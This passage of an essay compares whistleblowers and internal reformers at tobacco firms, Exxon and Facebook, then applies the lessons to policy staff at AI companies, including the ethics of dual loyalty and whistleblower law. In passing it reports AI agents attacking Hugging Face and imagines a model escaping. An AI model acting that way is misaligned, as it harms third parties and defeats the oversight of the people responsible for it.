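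In January 1983 the company let DeNoble submit the study to a journal, which accepted it. In July his managers made him withdraw it. They preferred another of his experiments, in which rats accustomed to high doses of nicotine behaved no differently when the doses stopped. One manager called that result "most important for PM and the industry", because scientists then regarded withdrawal symptoms as a classic sign of drug dependence. DeNoble said this was the only study the company encouraged him to publish. Both experiments may have been sound, but anyone who saw only the second would have thought nicotine less addictive than the company's full evidence suggested. OpenAI's economists later complained of a similar preference for favourable findings.

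Managers also asked DeNoble to review public health reports on nicotine addiction as if he were an outside academic, leaving out what he had learned in the company's laboratory. They wanted a reply ready in case someone had to answer the reports publicly. An honest scientist's skill could therefore have made the company's case look stronger than its private evidence justified.

Executives were more enthusiastic when DeNoble's results might help sell cigarettes. His team found that rats worked harder for nicotine mixed with acetaldehyde, another chemical in cigarette smoke, than for either alone. Executives discussed using the finding in a product for South America and asked for the most rewarding ratio of the two chemicals. DeNoble does not know whether the company ever used the answer. He had joined to make cigarettes safer, but his research could have helped make them harder to quit. That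 risk is relevant to anyone considering a similar job.

DeNoble presented his work at the New York headquarters in late 1982. Only one person asked a question: Ross Millhiser, a senior executive, who wanted to know why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". A few months later lawyers arrived at the laboratory and spent about half a year reviewing and copying its documents. In January 1984 managers told DeNoble to expand the laboratory, but on 5 April they ordered him to stop the experiments and kill the animals. They told him the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation.

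DeNoble had signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement. In 1985 Philip Morris refused to let him publish the research. The next year he and a colleague sent two papers to a journal anyway and presented a third study at a conference. A company lawyer wrote to say that he had broken the agreement, and DeNoble testified that his reaction was "fear". In 1994 Philip Morris replied that it had not censored his research in general and that some of it had appeared in print, as Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine* reported. That was true, but the company would not discuss the withdrawn paper. The journal's editor at the time said it was highly unusual for authors to withdraw an accepted paper.

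### How outsiders changed the tobacco companies

DeNoble's evidence became useful ten years after he lost his laboratory. He testified to Congress in April 1994, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was investigating whether it could regulate cigarettes. Kessler (2004), who led the FDA during the investigation, explained in *Written Direct Testimony* that the agency had to gather evidence on whether the companies intended nicotine to affect the body. Outsiders could measure the nicotine in a cigarette, but the FDA needed insiders and company papers to show why it was there.

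Jeffrey Wigand was vice-president for research at Brown & Williamson until the company fired him. In 1994 he secretly told the FDA that the company used additives to boost nicotine's impact and had genetically engineered tobacco plants. PBS reported that he repeated this in a November 1995 deposition for Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry. Mississippi was one of several states trying to recover the cost of treating smokers. Frontline's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* calls his deposition the most important evidence to emerge from within the industry. Brown & Williamson sued him, and 60 Minutes reported that it was also trying to destroy his reputation. He became a school teacher and remained under threat of industry lawsuits until the states and companies reached an agreement in June 1997.

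The company could attack Wigand's character, but it could not discredit its own documents that way. In 1994 researchers and reporters obtained thousands of pages that Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had copied at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel had written that it was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". Shortly before the documents surfaced, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

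In 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to limit their marketing and pay at least $206 billion over 25 years. In 2000 Philip Morris, which had made DeNoble withdraw his paper 17 years earlier, became the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine is addictive, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018).

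Philip Morris also began funding programmes that helped young people stop smoking. McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017), in *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, trace its interest to concerns about regulation. Even if executives funded the programmes to improve the company's standing with regulators, the people who ran them may have wanted to help smokers, and some smokers may have benefited.

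Neither DeNoble nor Wigand is known to have changed how his tobacco company dealt with the public while he worked there. Both had an effect later, when people with legal power needed what the two men had learned inside the companies.

### Accurate forecasts at Exxon

Exxon's scientists were warning executives about "potentially catastrophic" global warming by 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares every known temperature projection that company scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. The 16 projections came from internal memos and scientific papers. The paper counts a projection as accurate if statistical uncertainty could account for the gap between it and the observations.

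By that standard, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. They averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as projections by academic and government scientists. Supran and colleagues also compared them with a forecast of no warming. The average skill score was 67% to 75%, so the company's typical errors were roughly a quarter to a third as large as those of the no-warming forecast. Exxon's scientists also correctly dismissed a coming ice age and predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000.

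Exxon publicly exaggerated the uncertainty and disparaged climate models. Supran and Oreskes have given expert help in some lawsuits against oil companies, so they are not neutral, but anyone can compare the old projections with the temperature record. In fairness to Exxon's executives, they could not have known in 1982 how well the forecasts would turn out. That would justify telling the public that the forecasts might be wrong, but not promoting doubts that the company's own scientists had already rejected.

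Exxon's scientists had more freedom to publish than DeNoble did. Supran and colleagues examined 72 peer-reviewed papers that company scientists had written or co-written, and found that they overwhelmingly acknowledged that people were warming the planet. Anyone could read this research in the journals, but it did not determine what the company told the public. An AI company could likewise let its policy researchers publish candid papers while its lobbyists argue for something else. Officials who assumed that the lobbying matched the papers would trust the company too much, and the researchers would have provided cover even though nobody had censored them.

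Journalists found Exxon's internal memos about climate change in 2015. By 2023, more than 40 years after the first warnings inside Exxon, dozens of US cities, counties and states were suing oil and gas companies over what the companies had known and said about climate change.

### BP's exit from a lobby group and departures from Shell

BP is a more hopeful example. In the 1990s it left the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed limits on greenhouse gas emissions. In May 1997 BP's chief executive, John Browne, argued in a speech at Stanford University that companies should consider acting before the science was conclusive. Shell left the coalition in 1998.

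Policy staff at an AI company could press it to leave a trade association, as BP did. BP's exit made it harder for the coalition to claim that it spoke for the whole industry, but BP could leave without producing any less oil. It is also unclear how much BP's own experts contributed, since Browne was willing to act on their concerns. Staff influence is similarly hard to judge at Anthropic, whose chief executive already shares his staff's worries. BP later invested in renewable energy, but in 2025 it cut its planned spending on renewables and raised spending on oil and gas.

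Several leaders of Shell's clean-energy business, including the head of solar, storage and onshore wind, left in late 2020, shortly before the company presented a new strategy. The Financial Times reported that some left because they were frustrated with the pace of change. These managers ran parts of the business, so they had more direct authority than a policy adviser normally does, but Shell remained mainly an oil and gas company. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2024. Neither the departures nor the court order forced a lasting change.

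### Facebook's policy team and the integrity staff

Facebook, now called Meta, is the closest parallel to the AI companies because its policy department blocked changes that other employees thought would make the product safer. In 2017 the company created "integrity teams" to tackle problems such as false news, spam and fake accounts, and a task force called Common Ground to look for ways to reduce hostility between users. Staff had reason to think that Facebook contributed to this hostility. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a 2016 internal presentation which found that the company's own recommendation tools led to 64% of the times users joined extremist groups.

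At Facebook, every major integrity proposal that affected the ranking of posts needed approval from the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments as well as engineering managers. Employees nicknamed the review "Eat Your Veggies". The policy team, led by Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, could end a project by objecting to it. The team stopped one attempt to build a system for classifying extremely polarised content.

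A proposal called "Sparing Sharing" shows how the process worked. Facebook's ranking system gave someone who liked or shared 1,500 posts far more influence than someone who liked or shared 15. The most active accounts were also unusually partisan and more likely to behave suspiciously. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the integrity team for the news feed, wanted to reduce the spread of posts that these accounts favoured. Kaplan and other executives objected that this could hurt harmless enthusiasts. People who heard the discussion said Kaplan gave the example of Girl Scouts promoting cookies. He did not remember the example but said he had worried about publishers with keen followers.

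The dispute went to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. According to people briefed on the meeting, he told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%, and asked them not to bring him anything like it again. Uribe left within the year, frustrated that executives cared so much about how such changes would affect American politics. Chris Cox, the senior executive who had championed the work, later left over a different dispute, and the remaining staff lost his support.

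Kaplan told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he had approved some changes and was trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the others. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the review, said it addressed a reasonable fear that overzealous engineers would let their own politics shape the platform. Facebook's *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) gives another reason for the review, that critics had accused technology companies of failing to anticipate misuse of their products. These are good reasons to review changes that affect what much of the world reads, but weaker reasons to give a veto to the department that manages relations with politicians. Fox News reported that Facebook shelved Common Ground in 2018 partly because it feared accusations of bias against conservatives.

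When Cunningham left Facebook in December 2020, he wrote an internal post, *Political Influences on Content Policy*, arguing that the policy and communications teams often blocked changes that could harm powerful political actors (Cunningham, 2020). He cited changes to group recommendations that the company had rejected that July for fear of upsetting politicians during the election campaign. He also quoted Facebook's former security chief, Alex Stamos, who thought the core problem was that one department both set the platform's rules and kept governments happy. The writer appears to be Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI five years later after describing a tension between research and advocacy there.

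Cunningham wanted to separate the people who set and enforced content rules from the people who dealt with governments, as newspapers separate their editors from their business staff. A colleague pointed out that Twitter already had separate reporting lines for the two jobs. Another agreed with much of his argument but feared that following his advice could hasten the company's demise and so stop it from doing other good. Facebook's staff were evidently making the same calculation as the officials Thomson described, who gave way on one issue to stay effective on others.

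The episode also contains an argument for taking a policy job. Facebook's integrity staff had to persuade a policy department whose members were mostly responsible for government relations. Someone in that department who cared about integrity work could have argued for a proposal before Kaplan rejected it, or suggested a version he would accept. But that person would still have worked for Kaplan, and the kind of barrier Cunningham wanted would have helped every proposal, whoever held the job.

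### Zhang, Haugen and Béjar

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, found networks of fake accounts and pages that politicians were using to create the appearance of popular support. She got some of them taken down while she worked there, but after she reported one that promoted the president of Honduras, the company took most of a year to remove it. Facebook fired her in 2020. She turned down about $64,000 in severance, which would have required her not to criticise the company, and later went public. Facebook disagreed with her account of its priorities and said it had removed many such networks.

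Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on Facebook's integrity teams, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to Congress, financial regulators and the Wall Street Journal. According to one slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems.

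US state attorneys general were concerned about Instagram before the Journal published these documents. In May 2021, 44 of them urged Facebook to drop its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). But their national investigation began that November, after the Journal's reports, and led to a lawsuit in October 2023. The documents probably turned a general worry into something states could investigate and try to prove.

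The case went to trial in August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had later returned as a consultant, testified that the culture Zuckerberg had created made it "practically impossible to deliver features" that addressed users' wellbeing and safety, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Béjar was the states' witness, but his description fits how Zuckerberg treated Sparing Sharing. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record on child safety.

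Meta settled on 26 August, in the trial's second week and before Zuckerberg had to testify. It will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years. Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) called this the largest state consumer protection settlement with a single company outside the tobacco cases. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that the judge approved it the same day. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) put Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the maximum payment equals about a month of revenue.

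The changes to the product may matter more than the money. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that Meta must hide "like" counts from these users and offer them a feed that does not use an algorithm to hold their attention. An independent auditor will have wide access to information and may take concerns directly to the states. An internal safety team would want roughly the same position, but unlike such a team, the auditor can't be overruled by Meta's policy department.

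The settlement does much less about political hostility, the subject of the Common Ground team's work. The states sued mainly under laws on consumer deception and children's data, so those laws largely determined which of the insiders' concerns Meta had to act on. An internal warning about a harm that no law covers might have led only to bad publicity.

### The cases compared

The industries differ on five points that affect whether an insider's warning leads to change:

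| | Tobacco | Exxon | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff bargaining power | Low. Scientists worked in secret and had signed lifelong confidentiality agreements | Free to publish research, but little apparent power over public statements | Some, but the policy team could block proposals and Zuckerberg had the last word |
| Leaders' stated beliefs | Denied that nicotine was addictive | Emphasised doubt about climate science | Zuckerberg voiced concern about polarisation, then lost interest |
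| Documents | Leaked from 1994, with many more released through lawsuits | Journalists found memos in 2015 | The press reported on internal papers in 2020, and Haugen leaked many more in 2021 |
| Outside enforcement | Settlement with 46 states in 1998 | Dozens of lawsuits by 2023 | Settlement with 47 states in 2026 |
| Time to change | 17 years from DeNoble's withdrawn paper to Philip Morris's admission | More than 40 years from the first warnings to the lawsuits | Five years from Haugen's documents to the settlement |

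The tobacco companies settled four years after the first large leak, and Meta settled five years after Haugen's. Exxon's critics were still in court eight years after the memos came out. Internal documents therefore seem to matter most when somebody has a clear right to sue. The states had paid for smokers' medical care, and Instagram's users were dealing with one company. Climate damage comes from fuel that many companies sold and billions of people burned, so what one company owes is much harder to determine.

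Leaders' beliefs mattered at BP, where the chief executive chose to break with the industry, though Zuckerberg's behaviour suggests that reformers shouldn't rely on them. He had expressed concern about polarisation in private as well as in public, and the integrity teams had a powerful supporter in Cox. But Zuckerberg's interest faded as the teams' proposals became politically awkward and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook users' data, put the company on the defensive. When an AI company's leaders agree with its safety-motivated staff, the staff should still want protection that would survive a change in the leaders' priorities, such as a published commitment or an auditor whom executives can't dismiss.

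None of these companies is known to have faced a large group of indispensable employees who threatened to leave over its political conduct. The cases are therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI's researchers could achieve by acting together, since a rival would gladly hire them.

### Where AI companies differ

Tobacco companies' internal documents were so damaging because executives had publicly denied what was in them. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI already say publicly that AI could be catastrophic, so a leaked memo with the same warning would surprise nobody. More revealing documents would be a record of what lobbyists asked for in a private meeting, a test result that the company left out of a safety report, or a draft showing that executives had overruled their own experts on an amendment.

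Laws such as SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 also make AI companies disclose some of this before anyone sues. Some AI employees now have legal protection when they report dangers, whereas DeNoble had none and his contract required him to keep quiet. These laws are new, however, and OpenAI's exit agreements before May 2024 lasted for life, as his contract did.

Cigarettes and Instagram harmed people gradually, so the states could collect evidence for years and still protect later users. But a settlement five years after a leak would be of little use if a single AI system had already caused a catastrophe. Visible accidents can bring about change faster than documents. OpenAI asked California for stricter rules a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, while the concerns of its safety staff had led to nothing so specific in years.

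The Meta settlement also addresses a problem that AI companies often cite, that a careful company loses ground to careless rivals. If TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept comparable terms, the daily limit for Meta's young users will fall from two hours to one and last ten years instead of five. AI developers could make similar conditional promises, such as delaying a class of model for longer if named competitors did so too. Such a promise would address Anthropic's reason for abandoning its commitment to pause training. Policy staff could usefully draft one, because it would put little burden on the company unless its rivals also agreed.

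AI companies look like Facebook in one respect. Kokotajlo described OpenAI's lobbying staff as having a say over research papers. If his account is accurate, people who managed the company's relations with politicians also judged its safety findings. Cunningham had objected to the same mixture of duties at Facebook.

### Famous failures and quiet successes

DeNoble and Haugen are famous because their employers ignored warnings, someone obtained the documents, and a court or legislature took an interest. When an insider persuades a company to drop a harmful product, there are no victims and usually no lawsuit, so nobody looks for the insider's memos. Any list of well-known reformers will therefore overrepresent those who failed.

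The distortion could be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that insiders at 100 companies warn their employers about a serious danger and 40 succeed. Half of the 60 failures end in lawsuits that release the documents, while only one in 20 successes becomes public. Historians would know of 30 failures and 2 successes, and would conclude that insiders fail 94% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

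Facebook's integrity teams had partial successes. They got the company to promote news that appealed to a broad range of users and to penalise publishers that repeatedly shared false stories. The public knows about these mainly because Horwitz and Seetharaman were investigating the proposals that failed. Other changes may have gone through without a dispute and so left even less of a public record.

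Companies have the opposite incentive and advertise their successes. In its reply to the Journal's article, Facebook cited more than 60 fact-checking partners working in over 50 languages, which does not show how many stronger measures its executives had turned down. Many failures also stay hidden. Few people would have heard of DeNoble's laboratory if the FDA and Congress had not sought him out in 1994. Employees who gave up earlier or never wrote anything down are missing from the history. These hidden failures make the record look better than it was, so readers cannot simply assume that reformers succeeded more often than the known cases suggest.

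A fairer test would start with a list of proposals compiled before their outcomes were known. Facebook could have supplied one, since every major integrity proposal that affected ranking went through the same review. A researcher with access to those proposals could count how many the company adopted, weakened or rejected, and check whether the policy team's view predicted the result. An AI company could let an outside researcher do the same with every safety objection its policy staff raised to a draft position over two years, including the successful ones.

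## Dual loyalty, and when to object, speak publicly or resign

Policy staff speak to officials on behalf of a company, but the officials use what they hear to make rules for everyone. Ethicists use the term *dual loyalty* for jobs like this, in which someone owes duties both to an employer and to other people. The usual example is an army doctor, who must treat patients while also obeying a commander.

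### What a policy employee owes to each side

An employee owes the company loyalty, confidentiality and honest representation. Loyalty means working for any lawful position the company has chosen, even after arguing against it. Confidentiality covers trade secrets, unpublished test results and the internal debate over a bill. Honest representation means telling a senator's aide what the company wants, even if the employee disagrees. Taking the job to sabotage the company's lobbying would be disloyal and dishonest, even for a good cause.

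The employee has fewer duties to the public than to the company, but the duties to the public are harder to override. The employee must not deceive officials and, if the company is ignoring a grave danger, should warn someone who can act.

Suppose the company wants a bill to define a "serious incident" as one that injures somebody, and a policy employee thinks this would let companies hide a model's escape. She can give the aide she is lobbying the company's reasons and keep her own opinion to herself, because he knows that lobbyists do this. She can't honestly call the change a technicality. But if the aide has known her for years as a safety advocate, even her silence may mislead him. She can avoid that by telling him at the start that she will present the company's view, not her own.

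At a company whose leaders already warn of catastrophe, the duty to warn mostly concerns specific facts, such as a failed safety test.

OpenAI's 2018 charter says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", so an employee who objects to the company's lobbying can claim to be more faithful to its mission than the executives are. That may help in an internal argument, but it doesn't give them a legal right to disobey.

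### Rules for lawyers and engineers

Lawyers face the same conflict and have detailed rules for it. Most states have adopted some form of the American Bar Association's model rules. Under these rules, a company's lawyer who learns that an officer is breaking the law in a way likely to seriously harm the company must normally tell someone more senior, and if necessary the board. If the board does nothing about a clear violation, the lawyer may disclose it outside the company to prevent that harm. The lawyer may also disclose confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious bodily harm. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, lets lawyers go outside the company only to prevent a crime likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

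The model rules also state that representing a client does not mean endorsing the client's views, and they require a lawyer who appears before a legislature for a client to disclose that role. Legislators can therefore consider the argument without taking it as the lawyer's personal opinion.

In its code, the US National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If a superior overrules an engineer's judgement and this endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. The Association for Computing Machinery similarly tells computing professionals in its code to report risks, and accepts that they may have to blow the whistle. But few software engineers need a licence, so breaking these codes would rarely end their careers.

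Policy staff have no comparable code. Lobbyists' associations publish voluntary codes that call for honesty, but nobody needs a licence to lobby and no professional body can stop a dishonest lobbyist from practising. An enforceable code would make it easier to refuse an order, because an employee could tell an executive, "I would lose my licence if I said that," and any replacement would have to refuse too.

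### "If I refuse, someone worse will do it"

The philosopher Bernard Williams tested this excuse in 1973 with a story about a chemist called George. George has small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague offers to get him a post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will go to a keener man who will advance the work faster.

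If only the results matter, George should clearly take the job, since his family gains and the weapons arrive later. Williams thought this answer ignored people's special responsibility for what they do themselves and the commitments they build their lives around. He argued that asking George to drop his commitments whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best results treats him as a channel through which results flow. George would lose what Williams called his integrity.

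George's story also raises a problem of loyalty, because he improves the world only by being less useful to his employer than the other man would be. A policy employee who takes a job to keep it from a more effective lobbyist is in the same position and can hardly promise the company loyal service.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover was suspicious of refusing harmful work mainly to keep one's hands clean when the harm will happen anyway. But he thought people used the "no difference" excuse too easily. Refusing may encourage others to refuse, and accepting may make the work look respectable.

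Glover also argued against the idea that a very small contribution doesn't count. He imagined 100 bandits robbing 100 villagers, each of whom has 100 beans for lunch. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each has harmed somebody. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no single bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers still go hungry. Similarly, a dozen employees might each soften one phrase in a briefing until the document misleads, and each could truthfully say their edit hardly mattered.

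The replaceability argument, that someone else would do the job anyway, is weakest for policy work that depends on personal trust, where the risk of giving the company cover is also greatest. A company can easily find another person to deliver an amendment, but it may not find one whom a senator's aide has trusted for ten years. An employee can't consistently claim that this trust makes her unusually valuable and also that anyone else would have got the amendment through. The argument is stronger for routine work, such as tracking bills, which a replacement would do in much the same way.

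### Whether doing good overall excuses a false assurance

Suppose the employee has persuaded her company to support mandatory incident reporting, and the company now wants her to tell the aide that an amendment she considers harmful is harmless. She could refuse and still argue for incident reporting, so her good work on it doesn't require her to mislead the aide. That work excuses misleading the aide only if she would otherwise lose her job or most of her influence, and employees are likely to overestimate that risk when they want to avoid a confrontation.

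A better defence is that policy work always involves compromise. Legislators vote for bills with clauses they dislike, and an employee may honestly say, "My company supports this bill with this amendment", while wishing the amendment were gone. She goes wrong when she tells the aide, as her own judgement, that the amendment will do no damage. Doing good overall can justify staying in the job and presenting the company's position, but it doesn't make that judgement true or give the aide the information he needed.

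Even someone who thinks only about consequences has a reason not to lie to prevent a catastrophe, because other people also rely on the trust that the lie would exploit. If every safety-motivated employee vouched for a bad amendment whenever the expected gain looked large enough, officials would learn to treat them all as ordinary lobbyists and would then discount a warning that mattered.

### Why the threat to leave gives an objection force

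Hirschman, the economist who wrote about dissenters in the Johnson administration, distinguished leaving an organisation (*exit*) from trying to change it from within (*voice*). He argued that voice is more effective when people can credibly threaten to leave. Loyalty can also help, by keeping them there long enough to object. But once they have left, the organisation can no longer keep them by giving way.

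Some invented figures show when a threat to resign gives staff leverage. Dropping an amendment would cost a company $5 million, and replacing a lobbyist would cost $1 million. Executives who cared only about money would keep the amendment even if they were sure the lobbyist would resign over it. If losing a research team would cost $50 million and they saw a 20% chance of it leaving over the amendment, the expected loss would be $10 million, so they should drop the amendment. Once the team had left, they would have no financial reason to drop it, because doing so would still cost $5 million and would not bring the team back.

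This is one reason for policy staff to seek allies among researchers before a dispute. A threat to resign also has to be believable. Executives will discount it if the employee has made it before without acting on it, or if they know she can't afford to leave.

Hirschman noticed that leaving an organisation doesn't protect people from it if it can harm everyone. A customer can escape a bad car by not buying it, but an employee who leaves an AI company still has to live with what it builds. Employees in this position may think they must stay to prevent the worst, and Hirschman warned that this conviction can grow stronger as the organisation gets worse. Someone in Thomson's effectiveness trap could then keep finding reasons to stay, however bad the company becomes.

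### Objecting while keeping the job

Staff risk least and achieve most by objecting internally while the company is still forming its position. A written objection gives executives something to answer and leaves a dated record. Objecting still carries some risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissal may deter colleagues with doubts from objecting either way.

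An employee who loses an internal argument over a bill can ask not to work on it. US law lets some health workers refuse to take part in abortions, but it gives lobbyists no similar right, so she needs her manager's consent. If she gets it, the company sends someone else and she loses her say in the bargaining. Her refusal mainly keeps the company from using her reputation to support its position, which matters most when the company wanted her for that reputation.

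Staff who speak in a personal capacity reach outsiders directly. In 2025, while fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring, OpenAI subpoenaed critics of the plan, including Encode and the Midas Project, a watchdog. The watchdog's founder complained that OpenAI in effect wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). Jason Kwon replied that Encode had backed Musk in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, which raised "legitimate questions".

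Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, wrote on X that he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" and that the subpoenas didn't "seem great". He argued that OpenAI must not become a frightening power. He kept a senior post, and when OpenAI disbanded his team four months later, it made him its chief futurist. There is no sign that the company withdrew the subpoenas because of him. His statement showed the nonprofits that somebody senior disagreed, but it also made OpenAI look tolerant while requiring little of the company.

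Achiam had described his role as something like a public advocate, so criticism was arguably part of the job. A lobbyist who posted the same words would have to meet with legislators the next day, and they would not disregard the post just because it was made in a personal capacity. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activity. That probably helps an engineer who endorses a bill, but it is much less clear that it would help someone the company pays to oppose that bill.

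Employees who object publicly can spread the risk by signing a joint letter. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them, including four who still worked at OpenAI, withheld their names. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts while many of the risks they feared were still legal.

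The signers asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support open criticism, as long as it protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against staff who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

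The letter was well timed, coming weeks after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements and during the debate on SB 1047. Its requests have been fairly successful. OpenAI had already dropped most of its bans on criticism, and Anthropic removed them from its standard agreements too, according to the whistleblower support group AIWI. California and Illinois have since required large developers to provide anonymous internal channels. No US state has adopted the fourth request.

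A letter protects its signers more when more people sign it. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 later wrote that 394 of its employees had signed that summer's statement on slowing AI development. A company can't dismiss 394 people without disrupting its own work, but a policy team of 40 could never supply that many signers. Signers also tend to settle on requests they can all accept, which is why the largest letters contain the smallest requests of companies.

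### What whistleblower laws protect

A protected disclosure is a report to a recipient named in a law that forbids the employer from retaliating. It can stay confidential, and it may reach someone who can demand documents. It does little about legal conduct, which includes much of what worries safety-motivated policy staff.

| Rules | Who may report | Whom they may tell | Do they reach misleading lobbying? |
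|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and general labour law | Any employee for a violation, but only certain safety staff for a danger that breaks no law | The attorney general, federal authorities and some superiors or colleagues, plus other government agencies for a violation | Only false claims about catastrophic risk or the company's safety framework |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Covered employees | An anonymous internal channel and the attorney general's hotline | Probably the same false claims as in California |
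| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, current or former | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and superiors | Not named |
| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff and others | Internal channels and authorities, and the public in limited cases | False answers to a regulator's formal request, but not ordinary lobbying |

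SB 53 is the most important of these for now. According to LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can report a violation, such as a company's failure to follow its published safety framework. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" can report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. That risk must be one that could kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

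This group probably includes a policy researcher who helps write the safety framework, but not a government affairs employee who only presents it to legislators. LawAI expects that courts may have to decide who qualifies. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* is harsher, saying that the law protects only a narrow set of safety staff. That is mostly right about legal dangers, but it leaves out how many SB 53 violations an ordinary employee can now report.

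SB 53 covers only people employed under California law, so it may not help someone who works in a company's Washington office. It also excludes contractors, and therefore outside lobbying firms such as the one Anthropic hired in Sacramento. New York's general whistleblower law covers a wider range of dangers than SB 53, including serious harm to even one person, according to LawAI.

Whether misleading lobbying counts depends on its subject. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and forbids large developers to mislead about their compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. If a lobbyist told a legislator that the company's model couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon, and the company's tests showed otherwise, any employee covered by California law could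 probably report that to the attorney general. LawAI doesn't discuss lobbying, but nothing in its account limits the ban to published documents.

The ban would rarely cover an assurance that an amendment is harmless, because that is a claim about what a legal text will do. It also doesn't cover a company that praises a rule in public and opposes it in private. The federal law against false statements applies to Congress mainly in investigations and administrative matters, so lying to an aide about a pending bill usually isn't a federal crime either. The law therefore protects an employee who exposes a lie about the technology much better than one who exposes the kind of lobbying that safety-motivated staff are said to lend cover to.

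Even when the law protects reports about a subject, it may not protect reporting to the most natural person. For dangers that break no law, the statute's text on FindLaw lists the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power over the employee or the problem. It does not list the state senator whom the company misled. The statute does forbid contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects.

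California can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which is about what Anthropic took in every seven seconds in May 2026. The employee can also sue for damages, and once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have fired her anyway. But San Francisco Public Press points out that SB 53 does not mention lost equity.

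Policy teams seem to have helped shape these limits. Legislators narrowed the whistleblower clauses between 2 and 5 September 2025, just before the final vote. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Scott Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Wiener's spokesman said Anthropic had given "technical assistance", but there is no public record of who asked for the change. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Some policy employees may therefore have argued for weakening protections that they or their colleagues might later need.

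Illinois's whistleblower rules add little to California's. The California Legislature's summary of SB 53 shows that the law already requires an anonymous internal channel, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as an advance in Illinois's rules. LawAI notes that California law also requires quarterly reports to the company's board and provides a hotline run by the attorney general.

The proposed federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would do much more, protecting employees and contractors in any role, anywhere in the country. It would cover reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger", even if the company had broken no law. An employee could take such a report directly to any member of Congress. If a company misled Congress about the danger, a court might count that as a failure to respond. Someone who lost a $300,000-a-year job and won reinstatement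 after two years would receive $1.2 million, twice the lost pay, plus interest and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026).

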